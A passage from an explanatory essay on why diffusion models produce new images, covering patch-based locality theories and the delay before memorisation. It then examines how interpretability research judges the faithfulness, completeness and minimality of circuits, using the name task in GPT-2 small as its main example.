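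D(x, s) at p = Σₖ vₖcₖ, with vₖ proportional to exp(−‖xₚ − uₖ‖²/2s²)

Here xₚ is the patch of the current image centred on p, the uₖ are all the patches of that size in the training set, cₖ is the central pixel of uₖ, and the weights vₖ add up to 1. This is the ideal denoiser's formula with patches in place of whole images. To estimate one pixel, a program compares the pixel's surroundings with every training patch and averages the patches' central pixels, giving more weight to closer matches. It does this for every pixel, and then the sampler takes its usual step.

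The positive feedback now works patch by patch. Each small region settles on a piece of one training image, but regions far apart can settle on pieces of different images because their estimates at any step share no input. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They prove that if a run converges, every pixel in the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch most similar to the patch around that pixel.

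The simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, and the ideal denoiser would produce only those two. With patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the theorem implies that every pixel in a generated image has the majority colour of the nine pixels in its patch. A lone black pixel on white breaks this rule, as does a stripe one pixel wide. Stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy it, because any patch then has at least six pixels of the same colour as its centre. On a grid 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap round, 4,870,846 patterns of vertical stripes satisfy the rule, not counting pictures that aren't made of stripes.

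### How well does it predict real networks?

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on four datasets of small images. One kind was a ResNet with eight layers. The other was a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. They gave each network and its ELS machine the same 100 starting noise images and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel, using r², a measure of agreement that equals 1 for a perfect match. As a baseline, they compared the network's pictures with those of the ideal denoiser. These are the median results:

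| Network | Dataset | ELS machine | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | FashionMNIST | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net | MNIST | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | CelebA | 0.85 | 0.55 |
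| U-Net with attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

(One passage of the paper gives 0.90 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, but the abstract and the full results have the higher figures.)

On FashionMNIST, a formula that can only copy scores 0.80 against the U-Net, presumably because pictures of clothes on a plain background look much alike. A score of 0.93 there is therefore less impressive than 0.95 on CIFAR-10, where the copying formula scores 0.42. Even so, it is remarkable that a one-line formula can predict a trained network's individual pictures this closely.

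The ELS machine also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes draw trousers with three legs, and the ELS machine often does too when it starts from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli trace this to the last part of the run, when the patches are less than about five pixels across. At that stage, whether a region turns into a leg can't depend on how many legs are elsewhere in the picture.

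Besides the training data, the theory needs a patch size, which has to change from step to step because the region that affects a pixel shrinks as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli ran each trained network on separate noise images, compared its estimates at every step with those of ELS machines of various patch sizes, and kept the size that typically matched best. The sizes fell from large patches to 3 × 3. They have no way of predicting these sizes in advance, so the theory's predictions need one number per step from the network itself, which is very little compared with the thousands of pixel values in each picture.

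Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, which mark where the edges are, so the version in the table matches edge patches only with edge patches. Pictures from the U-Net trained on faces agreed better (0.90) with the version in which every patch keeps its original position, probably because eyes and mouths appear in much the same place throughout that dataset.

The last row of the table, for a network with attention layers, matters most for larger systems because most modern image generators have them. These layers let every part of an image affect every other part, which breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared the ELS machine against a publicly available U-Net with attention, reusing the patch sizes from their ResNet. The match dropped to 0.77, still well above the baseline. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have turned the ELS machine's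 muddled mosaic into a recognisable object, often with a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli have left it to future work to explain what attention contributes.

### Where does the locality come from?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the network's design, but the networks they measured were more local than their design requires. A pixel in their ResNet can depend on a region of up to 17 × 17 pixels, and a pixel in their U-Net can depend on the whole image. Both networks still ended up with 3 × 3 patches, so something besides the design must be shrinking them.

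Niedoba and colleagues found locality with a different method. They measured how strongly each output pixel of a network responds to small changes in each input pixel. Half of the total response came from a 3 × 3 patch at a noise level of 0.03, and from a 13 × 13 patch at a level of 30. They report consistent results for the two transformers, even though no convolutional filter forces a transformer to be local. They suggest that working locally is a good approximation to the ideal denoiser for most of training. When there is little noise, a small patch is enough to identify the training image it came from. When there is a lot of noise, every training image counts about equally, whatever the patch. The approximation fails only at intermediate noise levels, which is where the networks depart from the ideal. They also built a denoiser without any training, by averaging training patches and overlaying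 the results. Its estimates were closer to the networks' than the ideal denoiser's were.

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes locality to the training data. Its method, as described in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026), starts from the covariance of the training images, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. One can use this table to calculate the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums of pixels, and the pixels with large weights form the patch. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so the patches are local. If locality does come from the data, a dataset in which distant pixels varied together should produce a network that isn't local, whatever its design.

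The 2026 paper also adjusted the patches of three earlier methods to fit a trained network on CIFAR-10, allowing pixels within a patch to have different weights. All three then matched the network better. Plain square patches improved the most, perhaps because patches calculated from data were already closer to the best shape, which would mildly support Lukoianov's view. Fitting the patches to the network improves the predictions but weakens the explanation of why the network has those patches.

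Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, think that neither locality nor data statistics can fully explain why diffusion models make new images. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces from CelebA and started them from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, produced new and fairly realistic faces. With a fourth shrinking stage, which widens the region each pixel depends on, the network mostly copied its training images. With only two stages, the faces were badly distorted. A version with fewer channels (roughly, fewer numbers at each position) produced blurred faces. Wrapping the image round at its edges instead of padding it with zeros made the network ignore where things belong in the picture.

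Since all five networks learned from the same faces, the data alone can't explain why one copied and another didn't. The argument against locality is less complete. Kamb and Ganguli would expect a wider region to lead to copying, but the blurred faces are harder for them to explain, because that network had the same maximum region as the standard one. Levine and Weiss also trained simple networks with no locality at all. One with hidden layers of 1,000 units copied the 1,000 faces, while those with 500 and 100 units did not. So even without locality, a network won't copy if it is too small to store its training set. The experiments used only 1,000 faces and the results were judged largely by eye, so it is hard to say how much of this applies to large models.

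### Copying takes time

Another explanation is that a large model would eventually start to copy, but its developers stop training long before then. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the number of training steps before a model starts to copy grows in proportion to the size of the training set. According to Marion and Wu (2026) in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Favero and colleagues independently found the same.

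Marion and Wu checked this on CIFAR-10 with training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 images and U-Nets of 3 million to 201 million weights. Copying did start later in proportion to the number of images. Larger networks started copying sooner, but made better pictures before they did. Marion and Wu regard these results as largely settling why models trained on large datasets don't copy. They think the field should turn to the harder question of what a model learns before copying starts. Because even pure noise would be new, they separate novelty (the absence of copies) from fidelity (how well the pictures match the real distribution). They argue that no theory yet explains how a model achieves both.

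Their experiments also show that copying is hard to measure. The standard scores for image quality compare a batch of generated pictures with a batch of real ones. These scores were almost the same whether or not the real pictures came from the training set, even as the model went from making new pictures to making copies. In some runs, the scores also got worse partway through training and then recovered, which nobody has explained.

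Training time and locality can both help explain why a model doesn't copy, because a network's design limits which denoisers it can represent and training determines which of these it learns. If each output pixel can depend only on a small patch of the input, the network will generally be unable to copy however long it trains. Marion and Wu's U-Nets had no such limit, and they eventually did copy. For networks like these, a theory based on patches can only describe a stage of training. None of these experiments tracked whether the patches that best match such a network grow as it approaches copying.

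Models also don't switch cleanly from making new pictures to making copies. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) compared how accurately trained models remove noise from training images and from unseen images. The models did better on training images, especially at intermediate noise levels, and the gap widened with longer training and larger networks. During generation, the models' denoised estimates also became relatively closer to training images than to unseen ones. A picture that isn't a copy can therefore still reflect the training set more than photographs in general.

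### What has been explained?

"Why is this picture new rather than a copy?" is a contrastive question, and the theory of patches answers it as Woodward's account requires. It identifies a factor, how much of the image each pixel's estimate depends on, and predicts what would happen if that factor changed. If the patches were widened to cover whole images, copying would return. Levine and Weiss's fourth shrinking stage made roughly this change. The answer also covers a whole class of networks and any set of training images, much as Putnam's geometry covers any rigid peg, and none of this information appears in the record of a run.

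For small convolutional networks, the theory also applies to individual pictures. It explains why one pair of trousers has three legs, and it assigns every pixel of the ELS machine's picture to a particular training patch. But that assignment describes only the ELS machine, and the trained network almost certainly arrives at a similar picture by other means. The six main layers of Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet hold about 3.5 million weights, going by the sizes they give, while the CIFAR-10 training images contain about 154 million colour values. A network of that size can't be comparing its input with a stored copy of every patch. Kamb and Ganguli say they derived the theory from general principles, not from a detailed study of the network's interior.

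Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, worry that the ELS machine, though simple as an idea, requires adding up terms for every patch in the training data, about 51 million for CIFAR-10. They want a theory that needs only a few numbers from the training data, and they borrow one from physics. On grids of black and white cells and on MNIST, it correctly predicts how the statistical link between two distant pixels grows early in a run, but it doesn't predict which picture will appear. Predicting a particular picture still takes the whole training set, as Lillicrap and Kording would probably expect.

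None of this explains why a large text-to-image model put a boat on a lake. Such a model has attention layers, usually works on compressed images, and takes a prompt, and nobody has tested the theory of patches on that combination. Kaiser and Kollmann note that when a model takes a condition such as a class label, the ideal denoiser averages only the training images that meet the condition. That works for a label like "trousers", but if no training image has exactly the caption "a horse by a lake", there is nothing to average, and the training error doesn't depend on how the model responds to that prompt. Its output then depends on how the network applies what it learned from other captions, and Marion and Wu list performance on unseen prompts as a subject for future research. Even if locality turned out to matter in these models too, it would not explain why the picture has a boat, since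 a picture with a swan would be just as new.

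## What do faithfulness, completeness and minimality mean?

An explanation of the boat has to select, from the full description, the factors that the boat depends on. If one person names forty parts of the network and another names four, they need a way to decide who is right. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three standards for judging such a selection and tried them on a language model, where it is easier than with pictures to say whether an output is right. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) still lists the same three as the criteria for evaluating a circuit.

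### The definitions

Let M be the model and C a circuit, which is a subset of the model's parts. To measure how well the circuit does a task by itself, a researcher knocks out every part of M outside C, runs what is left on many inputs and averages a score. F(C) is this average, and F(M) is the intact model's average. If K is a set of parts, C∖K is the circuit with K knocked out as well, and M∖K is the model with only K knocked out.

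A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

A circuit is complete if it contains all the parts that the model uses for the task. To test this, the researcher damages the circuit and the model in the same place and checks that they still perform alike. For every set K of parts in C, this gap, called the incompleteness score, should be small:

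|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

If the model copes with the damage much better than the circuit does, something outside the circuit must be doing the missing work.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no irrelevant parts. For each part v in C, there should be some set K of other parts for which this difference is large:

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

Removing v should make a difference once K has been removed. K can be empty, in which case the formula compares the circuit with and without v. This version of the formula comes from the caption to the paper's results, because the one in the body has a misprint.

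In the post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván point out that completeness includes faithfulness. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is the gap between the circuit and the model, so an unfaithful circuit can't be complete. The name "completeness" is therefore slightly misleading, because a circuit can fail the test without having left anything out.

### Two circuits side by side

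Wang and colleagues use a small example to show why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose a model has two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the task alone. Each is a chain, so knocking out any part breaks it. The score is 1 if at least one of these chains works and 0 if neither does. The model also has a third chain, C₃, which has nothing to do with the task.

C₁ alone scores 1, the same as the model, so it is faithful. It is incomplete because, when K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit, which scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 1.

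C₁ and C₂ together are complete, because any knockout within them leaves the circuit and the model with the same working chains. They are also minimal, because when C₂ is already knocked out (K = C₂), removing any part of C₁ takes the circuit's score from 1 to 0. The definition needs K because removing a part of C₁ makes no difference while C₂ still works, so knocking out one part at a time would make every part of both chains look unnecessary.

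| Proposed circuit | Gap from the model | Largest incompleteness score | Largest effect of the least important part |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C₁, C₂ and C₃ (the whole model) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two numbers in a row should be small and the last should be large, so only C₁ and C₂ together meet all three standards.

### The name task in GPT-2 small

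The real test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Their score was the difference between the two names' logits, the raw numbers that the network gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

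This score already includes a foil, "John", so it can help explain why the model writes "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it writes a name at all rather than "the" or "his".

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit among the model's attention heads, the parts that move information from one token's position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12. They used a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one head's output with what that head produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only one chosen place later in the model. If the score fell, the head was feeding useful information to that place. Working backwards from the output, they found the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

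| Class | Number of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
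| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Supply the name if the name movers are missing |

The circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

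The account also covers some cases where the model's internal signals are changed. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about which name appeared twice and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced these with false signals and found that the score was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name. Each factor is 1 for the true signal and −1 for the reverse, and the name factor is 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the measured score was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

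To score the circuit, they also had to choose how to switch a head off. Setting its output to zero is arbitrary, because later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual output, and it gave noisy results. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences that contain three different names, so that no name is the obvious answer. They averaged within each template to keep the grammar the same. This removes information about the particular name while keeping the information that a name belongs there. The foil is therefore built into the knockouts as well as the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) found that other ways of switching parts off can give quite different results.

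### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers to check for similar heads they had missed. The score fell by only 5%, although the name movers seemed to do the final step and the model should have failed without them. When the researchers repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had started to supply the name.

They added eight of these to the circuit as backup heads, using a cut-off they admit was arbitrary. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they regard both the cause and the mechanism as unclear.

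The backup heads resemble C₂ in the small example, except that they do very little unless the name movers are missing. The definition of completeness requires an explanation to include them, which Niels and Iván describe as a design decision that one could argue for or against. Leaving them out leads to a bad prediction about what happens without the name movers, and on Woodward's view an explanation should get such predictions right. But a second person standing ready with a stone doesn't help to explain why the first person's stone broke the window. It seems reasonable to include the backup heads when explaining how GPT-2 small does this task, and to leave them out when explaining why it wrote "Mary" on one occasion.

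### How the circuit scored

The gap between the circuit and the model was 0.46 out of 3.56, or 13%, so the circuit kept 87% of the score. The 2022 preprint gives this figure, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* also quotes it. The exact number is uncertain, though. Versions of the paper differ, as the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the conference's website counts 28 heads instead of 26. An appendix table in the preprint puts the whole circuit at 2.62, which would make the gap 0.94. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports 3.24 for the circuit and 4.11 for the model, which is 79%. By all of these figures, the circuit does most of the task.

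Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a sample of them: ten random sets, each class of heads in turn, and sets from a greedy search that added one head at a time. The random sets and the classes had small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is most of the model's original 3.56. One combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mixed classes like this, it was unclear what the circuit was missing. The definition requires a small score for every set, so the circuit isn't complete, and Wang and colleagues say that it fails the hardest tests.

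Every head passed the minimality test, meaning that for some choice of K, knocking it out changed the score by at least 1% of 3.56. The largest change came from a duplicate token head. Knocking it out when the other two heads in its class were already knocked out lowered the score from 1.90 to 0.60. The smallest change came from two of the backup heads. Knocking out either one after many other heads lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41. The definition requires a large difference, and calling this one large is a stretch. The formula also uses the absolute value of the change, so heads that hurt performance count as much as heads that help. Knocking out one negative head when the other was already knocked out raised the score from 3.13 to 4.07, so that head counts as highly relevant even though it hurts performance on the task.

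A comparison with a simpler circuit suggests that the completeness test is useful. The simpler circuit had 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, and its gap from the model was only 0.1. Judged on faithfulness alone, it beats the full circuit despite having half as many heads. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit had left something out. The greedy search, however, found equally bad sets for both the simpler and the full circuit.

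They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added a sentence about John instead, as a control, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

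Even so, the 26 heads don't do the task alone. The model also has layers called MLPs, which process the information at each position, and Wang and colleagues left them all running. When they knocked out every MLP after the first, the score fell to −1.1, which means the model favored the wrong name. Their test also left in place many connections between heads that the circuit doesn't include. Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later ran a stricter test that removed most of these connections. The score dropped to 22% of its original value and varied enormously between sentences. His best guess was that the circuit is still one of the best small sets of connections to look at, but that many other connections matter and have no short description.

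### Passing and failing for odd reasons

Niels and Iván give an example of a circuit that passes the minimality test but is obviously too big. It has three nodes, and the network adds up their outputs. One node does the task perfectly by itself, while the other two always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. Knocking out only the +1 node or only the −1 node makes the total wrong, so the score drops from 1 to 0. Each of the three nodes therefore passes the test, although the first would do just as well alone. If we instead treat the cancelling pair as one node that outputs zero, that node fails the test, so whether a circuit counts as minimal depends on how we divide the network into parts.

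In this example, each part matters given the others, but a smaller circuit would suffice. Other papers use "minimality" for the stronger requirement that a circuit be as small as possible, as in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024).

A circuit can also look unfaithful because it does the task better than the full model. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied the three standards to newer models. They showed a model sentences labelled with made-up words, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and asked it to label another. Their score was the margin by which the model preferred the right label, on the same logarithmic scale as the logit difference. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, they kept 189 and replaced the outputs of the others at the last position in the prompt. The intact model's margin was 0.55,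 and the circuit's was 0.89 higher. Gao and Gao count this as a success, because the heads they left out mostly pushed the model away from the right answer. By Wang and colleagues' formula, though, the circuit is unfaithful, because the gap is larger than the model's whole score. Which verdict is right depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. The 189 heads may well explain how the model finds the right label, but they can't explain why its margin is so small.

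No single head in Gao and Gao's circuit matters much on its own. The largest drop from knocking out one head was 0.14, while knocking out twenty of the heads that read the labels cut the score by 0.74. That doesn't show the circuit fails the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, since no single part of C₁ and C₂ matters either until other parts are knocked out. Gao and Gao note that they haven't run that test, which would require knocking out other heads first.

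None of the definitions specifies how small a "small" gap must be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which also uses the name task, requires a circuit to be at least 85% faithful and finds that circuit size depends on the threshold chosen. Meeting a strict threshold can require a large part of the model. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a name-task circuit with 6,000 connections, about a fifth of the total in GPT-2 small, still had an average unfaithfulness above 0.2.

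### AND and OR

The two parallel chains are an example of an OR, because either is enough. Networks also contain ANDs, where both parts are needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works out which of these structures the usual experiments miss.

Researchers search for a circuit in two main ways. In noising, they start with a normal run, switch parts off, and keep those whose loss changes the output. In denoising, they start with a run on an altered input and restore the normal activity of some parts to see which ones bring the original output back.

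Their toy network has four inputs. The first unit works only if A₁ and A₂ are both on, the second works if either A₃ or A₄ is on, and the output is the number of units that work. In a normal run the output is 2, and with all four inputs off it is 0.

| Input | Output after switching it off in a normal run | Output after restoring it alone |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 1 | 0 |
| A₂ | 1 | 0 |
| A₃ | 2 | 1 |
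| A₄ | 2 | 1 |

Noising finds A₁ and A₂ but misses A₃ and A₄, because either one works without the other. Denoising finds A₃ and A₄ but misses A₁ and A₂, because neither does anything alone. Many search programs use noising but leave each apparently useless part off while they test the rest. Such a program would discard A₃ and then keep A₄, which now matters. If it started with A₄, it would keep A₃ instead. This is one reason searches for the same circuit can return different answers.

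Chen, Zhu and colleagues run both searches and compare the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to ANDs, and those that only denoising finds belong to ORs. Connections that both find belong to a third type, the ADDER, in which each part contributes its own share. The two lists must be about equally long, or the method will misclassify some ADDERs.

They tested the sorting on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections from each structure. For ANDs, losing one did about as much damage as losing two. For ORs, losing one did little damage. For ADDERs, losing two did much more damage than losing one. The results for pairs are better evidence than the results for single connections, which are not very surprising because they had used similar knockouts to sort the connections.

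The paper also uses "completeness" in a different sense. It treats sampling sets K as unreliable and instead counts a circuit as complete if the model can no longer do the task once the circuit is removed. By that test, A₁, A₃ and A₄ form a complete circuit, since removing them stops both units. But on their own they produce an output of 1 instead of 2, so they are unfaithful and therefore incomplete by Wang and colleagues' definition. Only all four inputs would be complete by that definition. Two papers that report completeness may have measured different things.

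A search for the cause of the boat inside an image generator has to allow for both structures. If the boat still appears when a part is knocked out, that part may have been drawing it in the original run, and another part produced it instead after the knockout. A part may also be necessary even if restoring it to a run without a boat doesn't bring one back.

### Judging the recipe and the full description

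The three standards also apply to pictures if we choose a score for the feature we want to explain. For the boat, F might be an object detector's score for "boat" minus its score for "open water".

The sampling procedure alone fails the faithfulness test because, without weights, a prompt and a seed, it produces no picture to score. We could supply another network, prompt and seed, but then the result would depend on which ones we chose.

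The full description, by contrast, passes the first two tests automatically. If the circuit is the whole model, F(M) − F(C) is zero. Knocking out any set K leaves the same model on both sides, so every incompleteness score is zero too. Passing this way requires no understanding of the model. Gao and Gao make a similar point about summing the contributions of all a model's parts to its answer. The sum matches the model's own score to within 0.05, but they call the match "an accounting identity" that doesn't test faithfulness.

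The full description isn't minimal if it includes even one part that makes no difference to the boat under any knockout, like C₃ in the small example. Large networks presumably have many such parts for any one feature of a picture, though proving that a given part is one of them would require trying every possible K. If F measured the exact value of every pixel, the full description might be minimal.

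Minimality in this sense does less than Strevens's procedure, which also weakens the premises it keeps. Knockouts can only remove parts, so a minimal circuit keeps every remaining part in full detail, which for the 26 heads in GPT-2 small is about five million weights. The circuit is understandable because of the account in words: find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other. None of the three formulas tests that account, because F(C) would be the same if every head had the wrong label. Wang and colleagues therefore had to test the labels in separate experiments. For instance, to check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

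## How can the faithfulness of an explanation be tested?

The explanation "The model added a boat because boats are common on lakes" would convince most people, but it might be false. In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* takes the same view, on the grounds that any interpretation is an approximation and so must miss something.

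Researchers who want to measure faithfulness can easily measure plausibility instead. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026), a language model explained why GPT-2 small writes "Mary" and not "John" in the name task. One explanation was that a certain attention head gave 66.5% of its attention to "Mary" and only 7% to "John". The language model's explanations scored 99% for quality, compared with 60% for sentences built from a fixed template. But the score was based on five criteria, which were whether the text mentioned specific heads, real attention percentages, the predicted word and each of the two names. An explanation that cited the wrong head could meet all five. Researchers would have to experiment on GPT-2 small to find out whether its choice of "Mary" depended on the head cited.

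### Same outputs, different workings

Checking that an explanation predicts the right outputs isn't enough to show that it is faithful, because two programs can give the same outputs but compute them differently. For example, the AB and AC programs both take four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 0 or 1, and they always give the same answer. The AB program checks whether a equals b and whether c equals d, and answers yes if the two checks agree. The AC program checks whether a equals c and whether b equals d, and also answers yes if its checks agree.

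| Inputs a, b, c, d | Checks in the AB program | Checks in the AC program | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | yes, yes | no, no | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | no, no | yes, yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | no, yes | no, yes | no |

Both programs output yes exactly when the number of 1s is even, so they agree on all 16 possible inputs. Someone who thought the AC program compares a with b would predict every output correctly but be wrong about how the program works.

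Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a match between outputs behavioural faithfulness. One example is the measure that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a stronger property, which they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation E has this property over a set of inputs to the extent that the values sᵢ it gives for each layer i closely match the activations xᵢ, the numbers that the layer produces. The explanation "It compares a with b" fails this test on the AC program at the first step.

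The definition assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm a model follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for this with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that it would be a miracle if scientific theories could predict new things without being roughly true. They first apply it to networks, which make good predictions about data they have never seen. That would be a strange coincidence unless a network's internal structure corresponded to something real, so there is an account of that structure to find, which they call the model's ur-explanation. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and intervening on those activations has the expected effects, that would also be a strange coincidence unless the explanation were close to the ur-explanation.

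The second step seems a sensible rule of evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which is harder to accept, because an explanation's success is evidence for it only over rivals that do worse. The first step covers only networks that generalise, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a model may have memorised some of its answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

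A complete trace of the computation automatically passes faithfulness tests, just as the full description passed Wang and colleagues' first two tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept such a trace as an explanation at the lowest level, but not usually a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

An explanation such as "it compares a with b" is also hard to test in practice, because it predicts a yes or a no, while a layer of a network produces hundreds or thousands of numbers. Someone has to decide which patterns of numbers count as a yes.

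### Keeping the cited parts, and removing them

Two simpler tests come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for explanations that cite words in a model's input. The sufficiency test checks whether the cited words were enough by deleting all the others and measuring how much of the model's original confidence remains. The comprehensiveness test checks whether the model needed the cited words by deleting only those and measuring how far its confidence falls. To test the claim that the word "lake" produced the boat, someone can try prompts with only that word and prompts without it.

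The same tests work on parts of a network. In the notation already used for circuits, with C as the cited parts,

sufficiency = F(C) / F(M)

comprehensiveness = 1 − F(M∖C) / F(M)

Sufficiency compares the same two scores as Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure, but as a ratio. An explanation can pass the sufficiency test and fail the comprehensiveness test, or the reverse. Citing only one input to an OR gives 100% sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness, while citing only one input to an AND gives zero sufficiency and 100% comprehensiveness.

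Both tests also put the model in an unusual state. A network with most of its heads switched off may fail because it has never run that way, and then the failure is weak evidence of what the heads normally do.

### The score depends on the knockout

In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* listed six choices that such a test requires: how finely to divide the network, whether to cut whole parts or the connections between them, what to replace the missing value with, whether to intervene at every word or only some, whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The paper compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

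The researchers then retested the name-task circuit, which had originally kept 87% of the model's score. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the figure. When they made cuts only at the positions that the circuit specifies, the approach they consider closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. Replacing the removed values with values from another sentence, instead of an average over many sentences, tended to lower the figure, as did cutting at every position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

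The score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's output favors the right name by 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's output favors it by 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, for an average of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower result on their circuit.

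Scores also varied enormously between individual sentences. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model gave the two names nearly equal probabilities. The paper concludes that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many single sentences, which matters for anyone who wants to explain one output.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, as an experiment with compiled models shows. These are small transformers whose weights come from a program that a person wrote, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One model computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary if its signal is replaced with the value from another input, because nothing changes, but essential if the signal is replaced with zeros, because that destroys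 the information. Earlier work had tested three search programs that replaced values with those from other inputs, but had graded them against the circuit that is correct when values are replaced with zeros, and had found them imperfect. All three recovered the circuit exactly when graded against the one that is correct for their own replacement method.

The replacement value therefore partly determines what the circuit has to explain. In the name task, Wang and colleagues' averages test only how the model picks the name, while zeros would also test why it writes a name at all. The order of averaging and the number of sentences in the average also changed the score, but those differences can't be defended in the same way, because neither choice changes the question being asked about the model.

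### Better than a random circuit?

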